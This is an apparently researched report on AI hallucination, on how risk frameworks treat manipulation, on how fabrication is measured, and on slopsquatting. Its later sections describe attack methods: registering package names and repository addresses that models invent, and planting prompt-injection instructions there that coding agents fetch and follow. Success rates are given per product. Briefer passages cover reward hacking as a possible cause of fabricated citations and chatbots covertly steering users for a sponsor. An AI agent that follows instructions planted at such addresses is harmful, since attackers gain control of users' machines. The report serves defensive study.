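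If a model reached the threshold, the company would develop safeguards such as further safety training, monitoring and action against abusive accounts. It would also write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which an internal body would have to approve before the model's release. The framework recommends protecting the model's parameters against theft by insiders and well-resourced groups, but nothing stricter, because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

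When judging the remaining risk, the company may consider what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally manipulative and has weaker safeguards, releasing another adds less risk. This reasoning is sound for one company at one moment, but if every developer follows it, the most careless one sets the standard for all. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an outside review, considers the update an improvement overall but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgement with limited external accountability.

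Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes harmful manipulation among its risk areas and concludes that the model had not reached the threshold. This means the company found no ability to manipulate people at a severe scale, which does not rule out manipulation at a lesser one.

The threshold also does not measure whether a model will try to manipulate people. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, examines this. In August 2025, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic almost always attempted persuasion when asked to argue for controversial or conspiratorial claims, but did so less often for plainly harmful ones. In the later test, GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had got worse. Of the three companies, only Google had a formal threshold for manipulation, so having one evidently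 does not guarantee that a company's models will show restraint.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The original version, from December 2023, tracked it alongside cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy, and OpenAI used that version to rate GPT-4o's persuasive ability as a medium risk. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and if the harm is instantaneous or irremediable. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

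The company said it would deal with persuasion by other means. These include its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts count as steering. That describes implicit manipulation well, but a sponsor's agenda isn't the assistant's own, so other rules about honesty have to protect users from the comparison site.

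Because OpenAI's framework leaves out manipulation, the company has no published level of persuasive ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. As a signatory of the EU code, however, it must still assess harmful manipulation in its most capable models.

Anthropic relies mainly on rules for the model's conduct. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for severe risks, it acknowledged the danger of highly persuasive models but said the capability was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. The constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how its Claude models should act and why, covers hallucination and manipulation more directly. Claude should influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict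 what it discusses, but may not have it deceive or psychologically manipulate users against their interests. Claude should also avoid expressing more confidence than it has, and inventing a precedent plainly violates that rule.

A rule like this applies to small harms as well as catastrophic ones, which is an advantage over a threshold. But the rule is an aim of training, and a model can fail to follow it. If the comparison site's instructions describe the sponsor's policies as the best on the market, Claude may repeat that claim in good faith.

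### What the disagreement turns on

| Scheme | Invented legal citation | Chatbot that covertly favours a sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's 2026 list | Yes, as misinformation | Doubtful; the separate list for agents comes closer |
| NIST's AI 600-1 | Yes, as confabulation | Poor fit |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No, because there is no manipulative technique | Only if significant harm is likely |
| EU code of practice | No | Only if it is part of influence on a very large scale |
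| Google DeepMind's threshold | No | No, because the harm is too small |
| OpenAI's tracked risks | No | No; other policies apply |
| Anthropic's constitution | Yes, as a failure of honesty | Yes, if it deceives users against their interests |

Much of the disagreement arises because these schemes address different audiences. OWASP and NIST advise organisations that want accurate systems, so they cover errors thoroughly but offer little for cases where the organisation itself is the manipulator. Article 5 is aimed at manipulative organisations, so it does not cover honest mistakes. A company could therefore meet all the security standards and still run the sponsored chatbot.

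The schemes also differ in how much harm they require. OWASP counts even a single false citation, while the developers' frameworks generally start at disasters. Google DeepMind has an intermediate tier, for harm that is significant but not severe, but applies it only to CBRN weapons and the risk of models undermining human control. It has no such tier for manipulation, so covert commercial steering of a few million people would fall below its threshold. It might also fall below the EU's if each person lost only a little.

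Google DeepMind and OpenAI also disagree about how to treat slow harms, although both start from a similar observation that manipulation usually works slowly and people have time to respond. Google DeepMind still tests models for the ability to manipulate people, but recommends less protection against theft than it otherwise would. Under OpenAI's criteria, a slow harm qualifies only if it is also irremediable. Google DeepMind's approach seems better, because slow harm isn't always reversible. A campaign that shifted opinion over several months could decide an election, and a country can't easily repeat the vote after discovering the manipulation.

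## Why do models fabricate, and how is it measured?

OWASP and NIST both advise companies to reduce false answers. How far a company can reduce them depends on what causes them, and judging its success requires a way to count them. Much recent work on both questions starts from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which OpenAI released in September 2025. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised and extended it for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They trace hallucination to both stages of a model's development. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers tune the base model into an assistant, and test scores influence which version they release.

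### Facts that the training text states only once

A model can give false answers by repeating mistakes in its training text. But Kalai and colleagues show that a base model would produce falsehoods even if every training sentence were true.

Their proof compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can sort this pile, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Those above a cutoff count as valid and the rest as errors, and the cutoff is 1 divided by the number of possible falsehoods. The theorem then says:

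error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and those statements' share of the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could predict the text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

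Suppose the training text never mentions a certain woman's birthday, and the model has to name a date. The best it can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error, which is wrong for the true half of the pile. Because no date clears the cutoff, δ is zero, and the formula gives 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model will name a wrong date 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

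For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues also derive a lower bound on a base model's error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is also about a fifth. Similarly, the share of facts that appear once indicates how many are missing from the text.

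The full bound subtracts some corrections:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of facts that appear once, *m* is the number of possible wrong answers and *N* is the number of training examples. If *s* is 20%, *m* is 364 wrong dates, *N* is 100 million and the model is well calibrated, the bound is about 18%. If *N* is only 10,000, the corrections exceed 20% and the bound is uninformative.

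This explains why models rarely get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong but often fail on a date that appeared in only one obituary. It explains less well why models have often made up references, since scholars publicise their work and most titles appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Letter counting is a clearer example of a task that models are poorly suited to, because they process tokens instead of letters. When OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

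The theory defines truth narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, on which this work builds, a fact is anything that the source of the training text could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a correct one.

Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a true answer function on every possible input. OpenAI replies that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, or declining to answer. The two positions are compatible, since a model that says "I don't know" fails to match the true answer but doesn't state a falsehood. A program with a small database and a calculator that declined every other question would never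 hallucinate, but it would be too limited for most people to want to use.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training removes many errors and could teach a model to abstain instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors to grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even an answer with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

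Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a confidence level that the tester has chosen. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

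*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering beats abstaining only when the expected score, *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*, and cancelling *pt* leaves *p* > *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 version of the paper mistakenly prints 2). A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5 and 9 at *t* = 0.9.

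The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 560 |
| Wrong | 400 | 90 |
| Abstained | 0 | 350 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 56% |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | 200 | 470 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | −600 | 290 |

Model A is more accurate, but Model B scores higher once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.13 points. A developer who chose Model A for its accuracy would be assuming that a wrong answer is barely more harmful than no answer.

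Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can adjust how often it abstains. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a remedy for hallucination in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the question did not state the penalty, the remedy reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the question did state it, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The improvement at zero depended on having the remedy pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

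It is harder to establish whether rewards of this kind cause fabrication. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared base models with post-trained versions of the same models on 900 questions about US court cases, scientific papers and medicine. Fabrication of citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training. Asking for citations made the post-trained models fabricate much more but did not do so for base models overall, a difference in effect of 47.8 percentage points. A separate comparison with requests for longer answers showed that length alone did not explain this difference.

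Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the temptation to fabricate was greatest, but it didn't. The paper concludes that rewards are a possible but unproven cause, because a model that had merely learned to follow instructions would also supply citations on request. Determining the cause would require changing the reward during training. The models were also smaller than today's leading ones. Whatever the cause, users who ask such a model for sources as a precaution may get more invented ones.

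### What the main kinds of test miss

In the simplest tests, such as SimpleQA, models answer factual questions from memory, without documents or a web search. These tests are easy to grade because each question has one short answer, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that exact-match grading can mark a valid answer wrong if it is missing from the answer key. The results are also weak evidence of how a chatbot performs when it searches the web or works from a company's files.

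Researchers test that kind of work by giving the model a text, asking for a summary or an answer based on it, and checking whether the text supports the response. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, compares every finished document with its source files and gives no credit to any that contains a material hallucination, however good the rest is. Such tests measure faithfulness to the source rather than truth, so a model that accurately summarises a false article passes. A checker that looks only for unsupported statements would also pass the summary that left the steroid out of the meningitis treatment.

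Long answers usually mix true and false statements, so a single verdict of right or wrong is too crude. Testers can split an answer, such as a biography, into separate claims and check each one, often with another language model as the judge. Russinovich and colleagues describe FacTool, which combines searches for evidence with models that check facts. These judges also make mistakes. Naboulsi's judge looked up citations on the web, and when its searches deteriorated during the study, it failed to confirm some real works and tended to count them as fabricated. Claim-by-claim checking also can't detect implicit manipulation through the selection of facts, because a slanted answer containing only true claims gets a perfect score.

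Other tests give credit for abstaining. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and doesn't penalize declining. This treats all errors as equally harmful. Kalai and colleagues object that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. Open rubrics let a tester vary the penalty, but real users rarely tell a chatbot how confident it must be to answer.

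Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Model B's rate would be 90 out of 440, or about 20%, and Model A's would be 100%. A model that can answer few questions correctly can still get a low rate by declining almost all of them. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the ranking.

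### Scores in late 2026

As of early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on AA-Omniscience v1.1, at 67, and the highest accuracy, at 79%. The difference implies it gets about 12% of the questions wrong and declines or only partly answers about 9%. When it doesn't answer correctly, it therefore gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

OpenAI's newest models behave similarly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Only Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra.

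Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate on the December ranking, at 4%. The rate is a share of the questions they don't get right, so they give wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions. But they also answer fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. Their net scores are no higher than 64, so they get at most about two-thirds of the questions right. If each wrong answer subtracted 3 points instead of 1, Fable 5.2's net score would drop from 67 to about 43, while the two Gemini models' scores would drop by at most 8 points.

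Scores on this test have risen quickly. When it launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. In 2026, the company reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 33, and GPT-6 Astra later led with 44. The current version, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Fable 5.2's score of 67 is therefore not directly comparable with the older results, but it comes from harder questions.

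A model's rank can change with the kind of test. CodingFleet's blog post *AI model hallucination rates 2026* reports results from Vectara's test of faithfulness to a supplied text, in which GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 9.3% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 12.0%. On AA-Omniscience, which tests memory, Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 26 to 20. Both models are older than today's leaders and the post is a second-hand source, but a buyer choosing a model to summarise contracts should not rely on a test of memory.

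### Detecting fabrication by asking again

A benchmark estimates how often a model is wrong, but not whether a particular answer is wrong. Asking the same question again can help, because inconsistent answers suggest that the model is guessing. OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in the autumn.

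Semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, measures this kind of disagreement. It starts with several answers to the same question; *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), for example, uses 25. A second model compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other, so "She was born in Paris" and "Paris was her birthplace" count as one meaning. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all the groups. It is 0 when every answer means the same thing, 0.33 when one answer in ten differs, and 1.10 for DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays. A higher entropy means the model is more likely to be making things up.

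For long answers, *Reliability Scales Inversely* applies the method to one claim at a time. The detector checks whether each repeated answer supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, then computes the entropy over those three groups.

Semantic entropy improves on comparing words by comparing the meanings of answers, so harmless differences in phrasing no longer look like uncertainty. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes its detection as strong across tasks, but notes that it needs several runs per question and doesn't identify the cause of an error. Results also vary with the test. *BEACON* (2026) measured a score of only 0.595 for semantic entropy alone, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Its own detector, which combines semantic entropy with 30 other signals, reached 0.825 on the same benchmark. *BEACON* used the benchmark to promote this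 rival detector, so the low score doesn't establish how well semantic entropy works in general.

A more basic weakness is that the method detects inconsistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent when the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further answers all mean the same thing. The entropy is then zero, as it would be for a well-known fact. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of hallucinations from a small model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, were identical in all ten runs. It proposes training the model to vary its answers when it is uncertain, so that more of its errors show up as disagreement.

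This limitation is more serious for security than the 12% figure implies, because recurring errors are the easiest to exploit and semantic entropy is most likely to miss them. The remedy that Kalai and colleagues tested also misses them, because a model that gives the same wrong answer twice will not abstain.

### What retrieval and training to abstain have achieved

Retrieval, the search for documents before a model answers, helps with rare facts because a single mention of a birthday is enough if the search finds it. Several studies that OpenAI cites found that retrieval reduces hallucination.

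Letting a model retrieve documents before it answers doesn't eliminate fabrication. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found fabrication rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools, although these tools search a database of cases first. The search may return the wrong case, or the model may add something the case doesn't say. If the search finds nothing useful, a model trained on accuracy still has an incentive to guess. Retrieval can also bring in false sources.

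*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that gives models some reward for answering "I don't know." Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controls the balance between wrong answers and unanswered questions.

A developer who fixes that balance in training has to choose one level of caution for everyone, though a pharmacist needs a more cautious model than someone writing a pub quiz. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains models to follow a confidence level stated in the prompt. According to the paper, an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues did not produce different behaviour at different levels. *I-CALM* (2026) states the rewards and penalties in the prompt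 without retraining the model, so a company can try it on a model it rents.

Allowing a model to abstain doesn't always make it do so. In Naboulsi's study, models almost never abstained even when the prompt allowed it. Naboulsi contrasts this with Ren and colleagues' work on stronger 2026 models, where prompts that discouraged shortcuts and allowed abstention raised the abstention rate from 0% to 27.3%. A model also needs some sign that it may be wrong before it will abstain. If it has learned a common misconception, or gives an invented address with high confidence, even a severe penalty won't make it decline.

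### Why an average error rate is a poor measure of security risk

Suppose two internet providers run support chatbots that each answer 10,000 questions a week and get 1% of them wrong. One chatbot's 100 errors are unrelated, such as an old price or a wrong opening time. The other gives the same nonexistent login address 100 times, which makes that address worth registering for a fraudster. The average error rate doesn't show this difference, but counting how often each wrong answer recurs would.

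An average hallucination rate also depends on which questions the tester chose. Russinovich and colleagues give rates for older models ranging from 2% for short summaries to 50% for complex tasks and specialised fields such as law and healthcare. An attacker can concentrate on the subject where a model does worst, and people who ask about that subject are exposed even if the model does well on others.

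The average is also misleading for agents. Russinovich and colleagues warn that errors multiply when one agent's output becomes the next one's input. If each of 20 steps has a 1% chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in the whole task is 18%. A score for single answers also doesn't measure how serious an error is, such as whether the agent misstated a date or typed a password into a stranger's page.

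## How do attackers exploit names that models invent?

An invented software package is one of the easiest hallucinations to exploit, because an outsider can create a real package with that name. Programmers use public registries to install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code for jobs such as reading a PDF or drawing a chart. PyPI, the registry for the Python language, has about 857,000 package names, and npm, the one for JavaScript, has about 4.2 million. When a programmer types an install command and a name, the registry sends whatever the owner of that exact name has uploaded. Anyone with an email address can upload a package, and neither registry reviews a first upload, according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026).

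### From an invented name to a hostile package

If a model recommends a package whose name it invented, the install command normally fails and the programmer loses a minute. But if a slopsquatter has already registered the name, the command succeeds and the slopsquatter's code runs on the programmer's computer. Such an attack is cheap to prepare, since uploading a package is free and Churilov spent about $1,160 on usage fees to survey the package names that five models invented.

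*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the term "slopsquatting" to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. The term combines "slop", slang for careless AI output, with "typosquatting", an older trick that relies on people mistyping the name of a real package.

Models often surround a false name with convincing detail. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a request for help with a nonexistent npm package, which fooled 16 of 17 models. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, supplied an install command, a usage example, options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which hallucinated least in the study, attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft. A programmer who believes that Microsoft made a package has less reason to look it up. The user supplied the false name in both cases, so these examples show models readily accepting false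 names rather than inventing them.

### How often models invent package names

The usual baseline is a study by Spracklen and colleagues, who used 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024 to generate 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, whose parameters anyone can download. People still often quote a single figure of 19.7%, or one package in five. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes clear that this figure comes from the same study. It combines all 16 models and is close to the open models' rate because open models made up most of the sample, so it is a poor guide to the commercial models of 2026.

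Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. About half of the 39,969 questions came from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model had written the rest. In November 2026, Churilov looked up every suspicious name in the live registries with two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as invented only if no such package existed when the model gave its answer.

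| Model | Invented share of all package mentions | Python | JavaScript | Answers with at least one invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the questions, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package. This is why it has the highest rate by one measure and the lowest by the other.

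Commercial models had barely improved in two years. The lowest rate in this test, 3.63%, is nearly the same as the 3.59% that Spracklen and colleagues measured for GPT-4 Turbo. Open models used to do much worse than commercial ones, but the best open model, DeepSeek V3.2, now falls within the commercial range. None of the five models tested is among the strongest of December 2026, and they answered without searching a registry, which a coding agent can do. However, the questions have been public since January 2025, so the models may have trained on them, which would make the measured rates too low.

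These results come from the fourth version of the paper, which replaces all the figures in the earlier ones. Checking the live registries lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Most of the mistakes in the earlier versions came from Python packages that have one name for installation and another in code. For example, programmers install Pillow but write "import PIL", and the earlier versions counted many such correct lines as hallucinations.

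Small models that people run on their own computers seem to invent package names much more often. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, tested eight open models in four programming languages and found an average rate of 29.7%, ranging from 16% to 48% across models. But they asked only for a list of packages, which itself encourages invention. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, found that GPT-4o-mini invented 8% of its Python packages when it answered ordinary questions, but 37% when they asked it to name a package. The rates for small and large models are therefore not directly comparable.

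### The names that all five models invent

The five models in Churilov's test invented 2,282 different names, including 104 that all five invented. An attacker who registers one of those 104 names could reach users of four companies' models.

The models mentioned invented packages 6,363 times. The 104 shared names make up less than 5% of the different names but about 42% of the mentions (2,699). Across 199,840 answers, that is about 1.35 mentions per 100 answers. A company whose programmers asked 1,000 similar questions a week would see shared names 13 or 14 times a week.

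Some of those mentions are not exploitable. Of the 104 names, 88 are PyPI names and 16 are npm names. Four of the npm names, with 148 mentions, belong to a section of the registry that an organisation controls, so outsiders can't register them. The security company Socket judged the other 12 npm names registrable, but the models mentioned them only 61 times, so nearly all of the exposure depends on the PyPI names. PyPI's security team said in spring 2026 that outsiders could register 41 names on an earlier version of the list, but didn't identify them. Churilov has since removed about a quarter of the PyPI names on that version. It is unknown how many of the 104 names outsiders could register today.

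More than half of the shared names are one character away from a real package's name. Registries already look for names like these because typosquatters use them too. The other 46 are harder to spot because they don't closely resemble any real package's name.

### Do attackers register these names?

Outsiders had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, about 1.1%, within roughly six months of Churilov's test. One had carried malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and one of those was labeled a name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the other 22. Attackers therefore used between one and 23 of the invented names, or 0.04% to 1% of the total. Researchers and defenders also register such names to keep attackers from using them, so the true number is probably well below 23.

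An accident made it possible to test whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. Churilov reported the shared names privately to PyPI and Socket in April 2026, but the next day the list went into a public folder by mistake and stayed public until November. During that time, outsiders registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% in each case.

The main comparison was between published names and unpublished names that four of the five models had invented, matched by length and by how often they came up. Outsiders registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones. Publication therefore had no detectable effect, but with groups this small the test could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. Few attackers may have seen the list, since people downloaded the archived copy only 20 times. The result is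 reassuring about this leak, but it is not a good reason to publish such lists.

The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Churilov calls these names natural targets because the models still recommend them. But npm had already replaced 13 of the packages with its own placeholders, and Socket considers names held this way unexploitable. The other ten were on PyPI. The original attackers may have been ordinary typosquatters, so the earlier malware does not prove that they chose the names because models invent them.

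### The npm campaign of August 2026

In a much larger attack that summer, which at first looked like slopsquatting, someone published hundreds of malicious packages on npm over 48 hours. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* says each package came with instructions for programmers to load it with a single line of code. That line installed a program that stole data and gave the attacker remote control of the computer. The Hacker News (2026) put the total at nearly 800 packages, and the security company Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* put it higher.

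Despite its title, the OpenSourceMalware report says only that the packages "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names". Some coverage dropped this uncertainty. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) states in its headline that the packages exploited AI hallucinations.

A package name can be plausible without being one that models invent. Sonatype linked the early packages partly through shared naming patterns, as one would expect if the attacker had generated names in batches from a few themes. To establish slopsquatting, an investigator would have to ask models ordinary programming questions and show that they recommended these names before the attacker registered them. Without such a test, the campaign is good evidence that attackers can flood a registry with believable names, but it shouldn't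 count as a confirmed case of slopsquatting.

Attackers can also get models to recommend packages that already exist. The Taiwanese news article *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026) describes a North Korean group that published working packages, wrote their documentation to attract recommendations from models, and hid malware in other packages that these depended on. This attack requires no hallucination, and a programmer who checked the recommended package would find that it was real and worked as described.

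### Agents that install things themselves

A programmer may notice that a recommended package looks odd, but an agent that writes code, installs the packages it requires and runs it can do so without that check. 張 reports that in January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered an npm name that coding agents kept putting into their code, and that 237 projects on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, downloaded it within weeks. The figure is second-hand and doesn't establish how many computers ran the package, but it suggests that an invented name can spread from one project to another before anyone registers it.

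Attackers can also exploit invented names when agents download things other than packages. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user asks an agent to fetch a popular GitHub project. The project's address includes its owner's name, which users rarely remember, so the agent's model has to supply it. If the model guesses the wrong owner, the agent may go to an address that an attacker has registered. The researchers call this adversarial HalluSquatting. They found the same problem with "skills", add-ons that teach an agent a new task. Models invented the address in up to 85% of requests to copy a project and up to 100% of requests to install a skill.

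The attacker leaves instructions for the agent at the address the model invented, which turns the hallucination into a prompt injection. The user makes an ordinary request, the model sends the agent to that address, and the agent follows the instructions it finds there. An attacker who did this to many computers could control them together as a botnet.

Spira and colleagues tested the whole sequence on real products. Coding assistants fetched the planted project and carried out its instructions in 20% to 65% of runs. One version of Cursor was among the lowest, fetching the project in 7 of 20 runs and following its instructions in 4 of those 7. Windsurf had the highest rate, fetching the project in all 20 runs and following its instructions in 13. For personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which install skills, the rates were 40% to 100%.

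Each of these figures comes from only 10 or 20 runs, and the researchers looked for popular targets whose addresses models tend to get wrong, so the percentages do not measure how often ordinary requests go wrong. Still, the attack worked on every product in the results, with models from several companies, and the attacker did not need a way to send the victim anything. Because the attack relies on the agent filling in an address from memory, a fairly simple precaution may be for the agent to look up the owner or ask the user for the full address.

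### Invented web addresses

An invented address inside a program can harm many more people than the false login addresses in Netcraft's test, which would mainly endanger the person who asked for them. Websites often load parts of their code from another domain each time someone visits. If a model writes an unregistered domain into a website's code and the programmer doesn't notice, whoever buys that domain can send hostile code to every visitor.

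Li and Gao measured such errors in the output of four older models from the GPT and Llama families. On average, 1.7% to 3.4% of the domains in each model's code were available for someone to take over. At least one was a real domain whose registration had lapsed. It had belonged to the makers of a JavaScript package that people still downloaded 433 times a week. The rate also depends on how a programmer asks. For one Llama model, it was 0.3% with ordinary questions and 4.6% when the researchers asked it to recommend a package.

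The same models did much worse with plugins for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically. Between 70% and 96% of the plugins they named could not be found. Many of the GitHub accounts in those plugins' addresses existed, which kept outsiders from claiming them, but 15% to 35% were open to takeover. One model named 26 plugins under a single nonexistent account, so an attacker could have claimed all 26 by registering that account.

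A company can restrict its own chatbot to an approved list of login addresses, but a general-purpose chatbot has to be able to link to almost any site. Password managers give its users some protection because they normally offer a saved password only at the domain where the user saved it. They don't protect someone who copies the password into the false page by hand.

### Which defences work?

Some defences against slopsquatting make a model invent fewer names, and others check a name before anyone installs the package. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested such checks on 300 Python requests, about a third of which they designed to provoke invented names. The table compares the main defences. Its percentages come from different models and questions, so the size of each improvement matters more than the final rate.

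| Defence | Measured effect | If an attacker already owns the name |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to check its own packages | Halved the rate in Li and Gao's test; reduced it from 29.7% to 25.6% in Djire and colleagues' | The model may still recommend it |
| Giving the model registry entries to read | 29.7% to 18.1% on average (Djire and colleagues) | The attacker's entry may be among them |
| Retraining the model on valid packages | 16.1% to 2.7% for one model, 26.3% to 10.3% for another (Liu and colleagues) | The model is less likely to suggest it, but still can |
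| Restricting names as the model writes them | To 0% for all five models (Liu and colleagues) | Allowed if the list includes it |
| Checking that the package exists | Caught about half of the names that Raj and Sahu flagged | Passes |
| Checking the package's metadata | Flagged the other half (Raj and Sahu) | Flagged, unless the metadata looks genuine |
| Installing only from an approved list | Blocks every name outside the list by design | Blocked, unless someone approves it |

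A model that checks its own answer relies on the same memory that produced the mistake. A second model may not help much if it has learned the same wrong names. When a small Llama model repeatedly failed to produce clean code, Raj and Sahu passed the request to a larger Llama model, which also failed in 71 of 85 cases. They recommend using a model from a different family, which seems sensible but would help least against the names that all five of Churilov's models invented.

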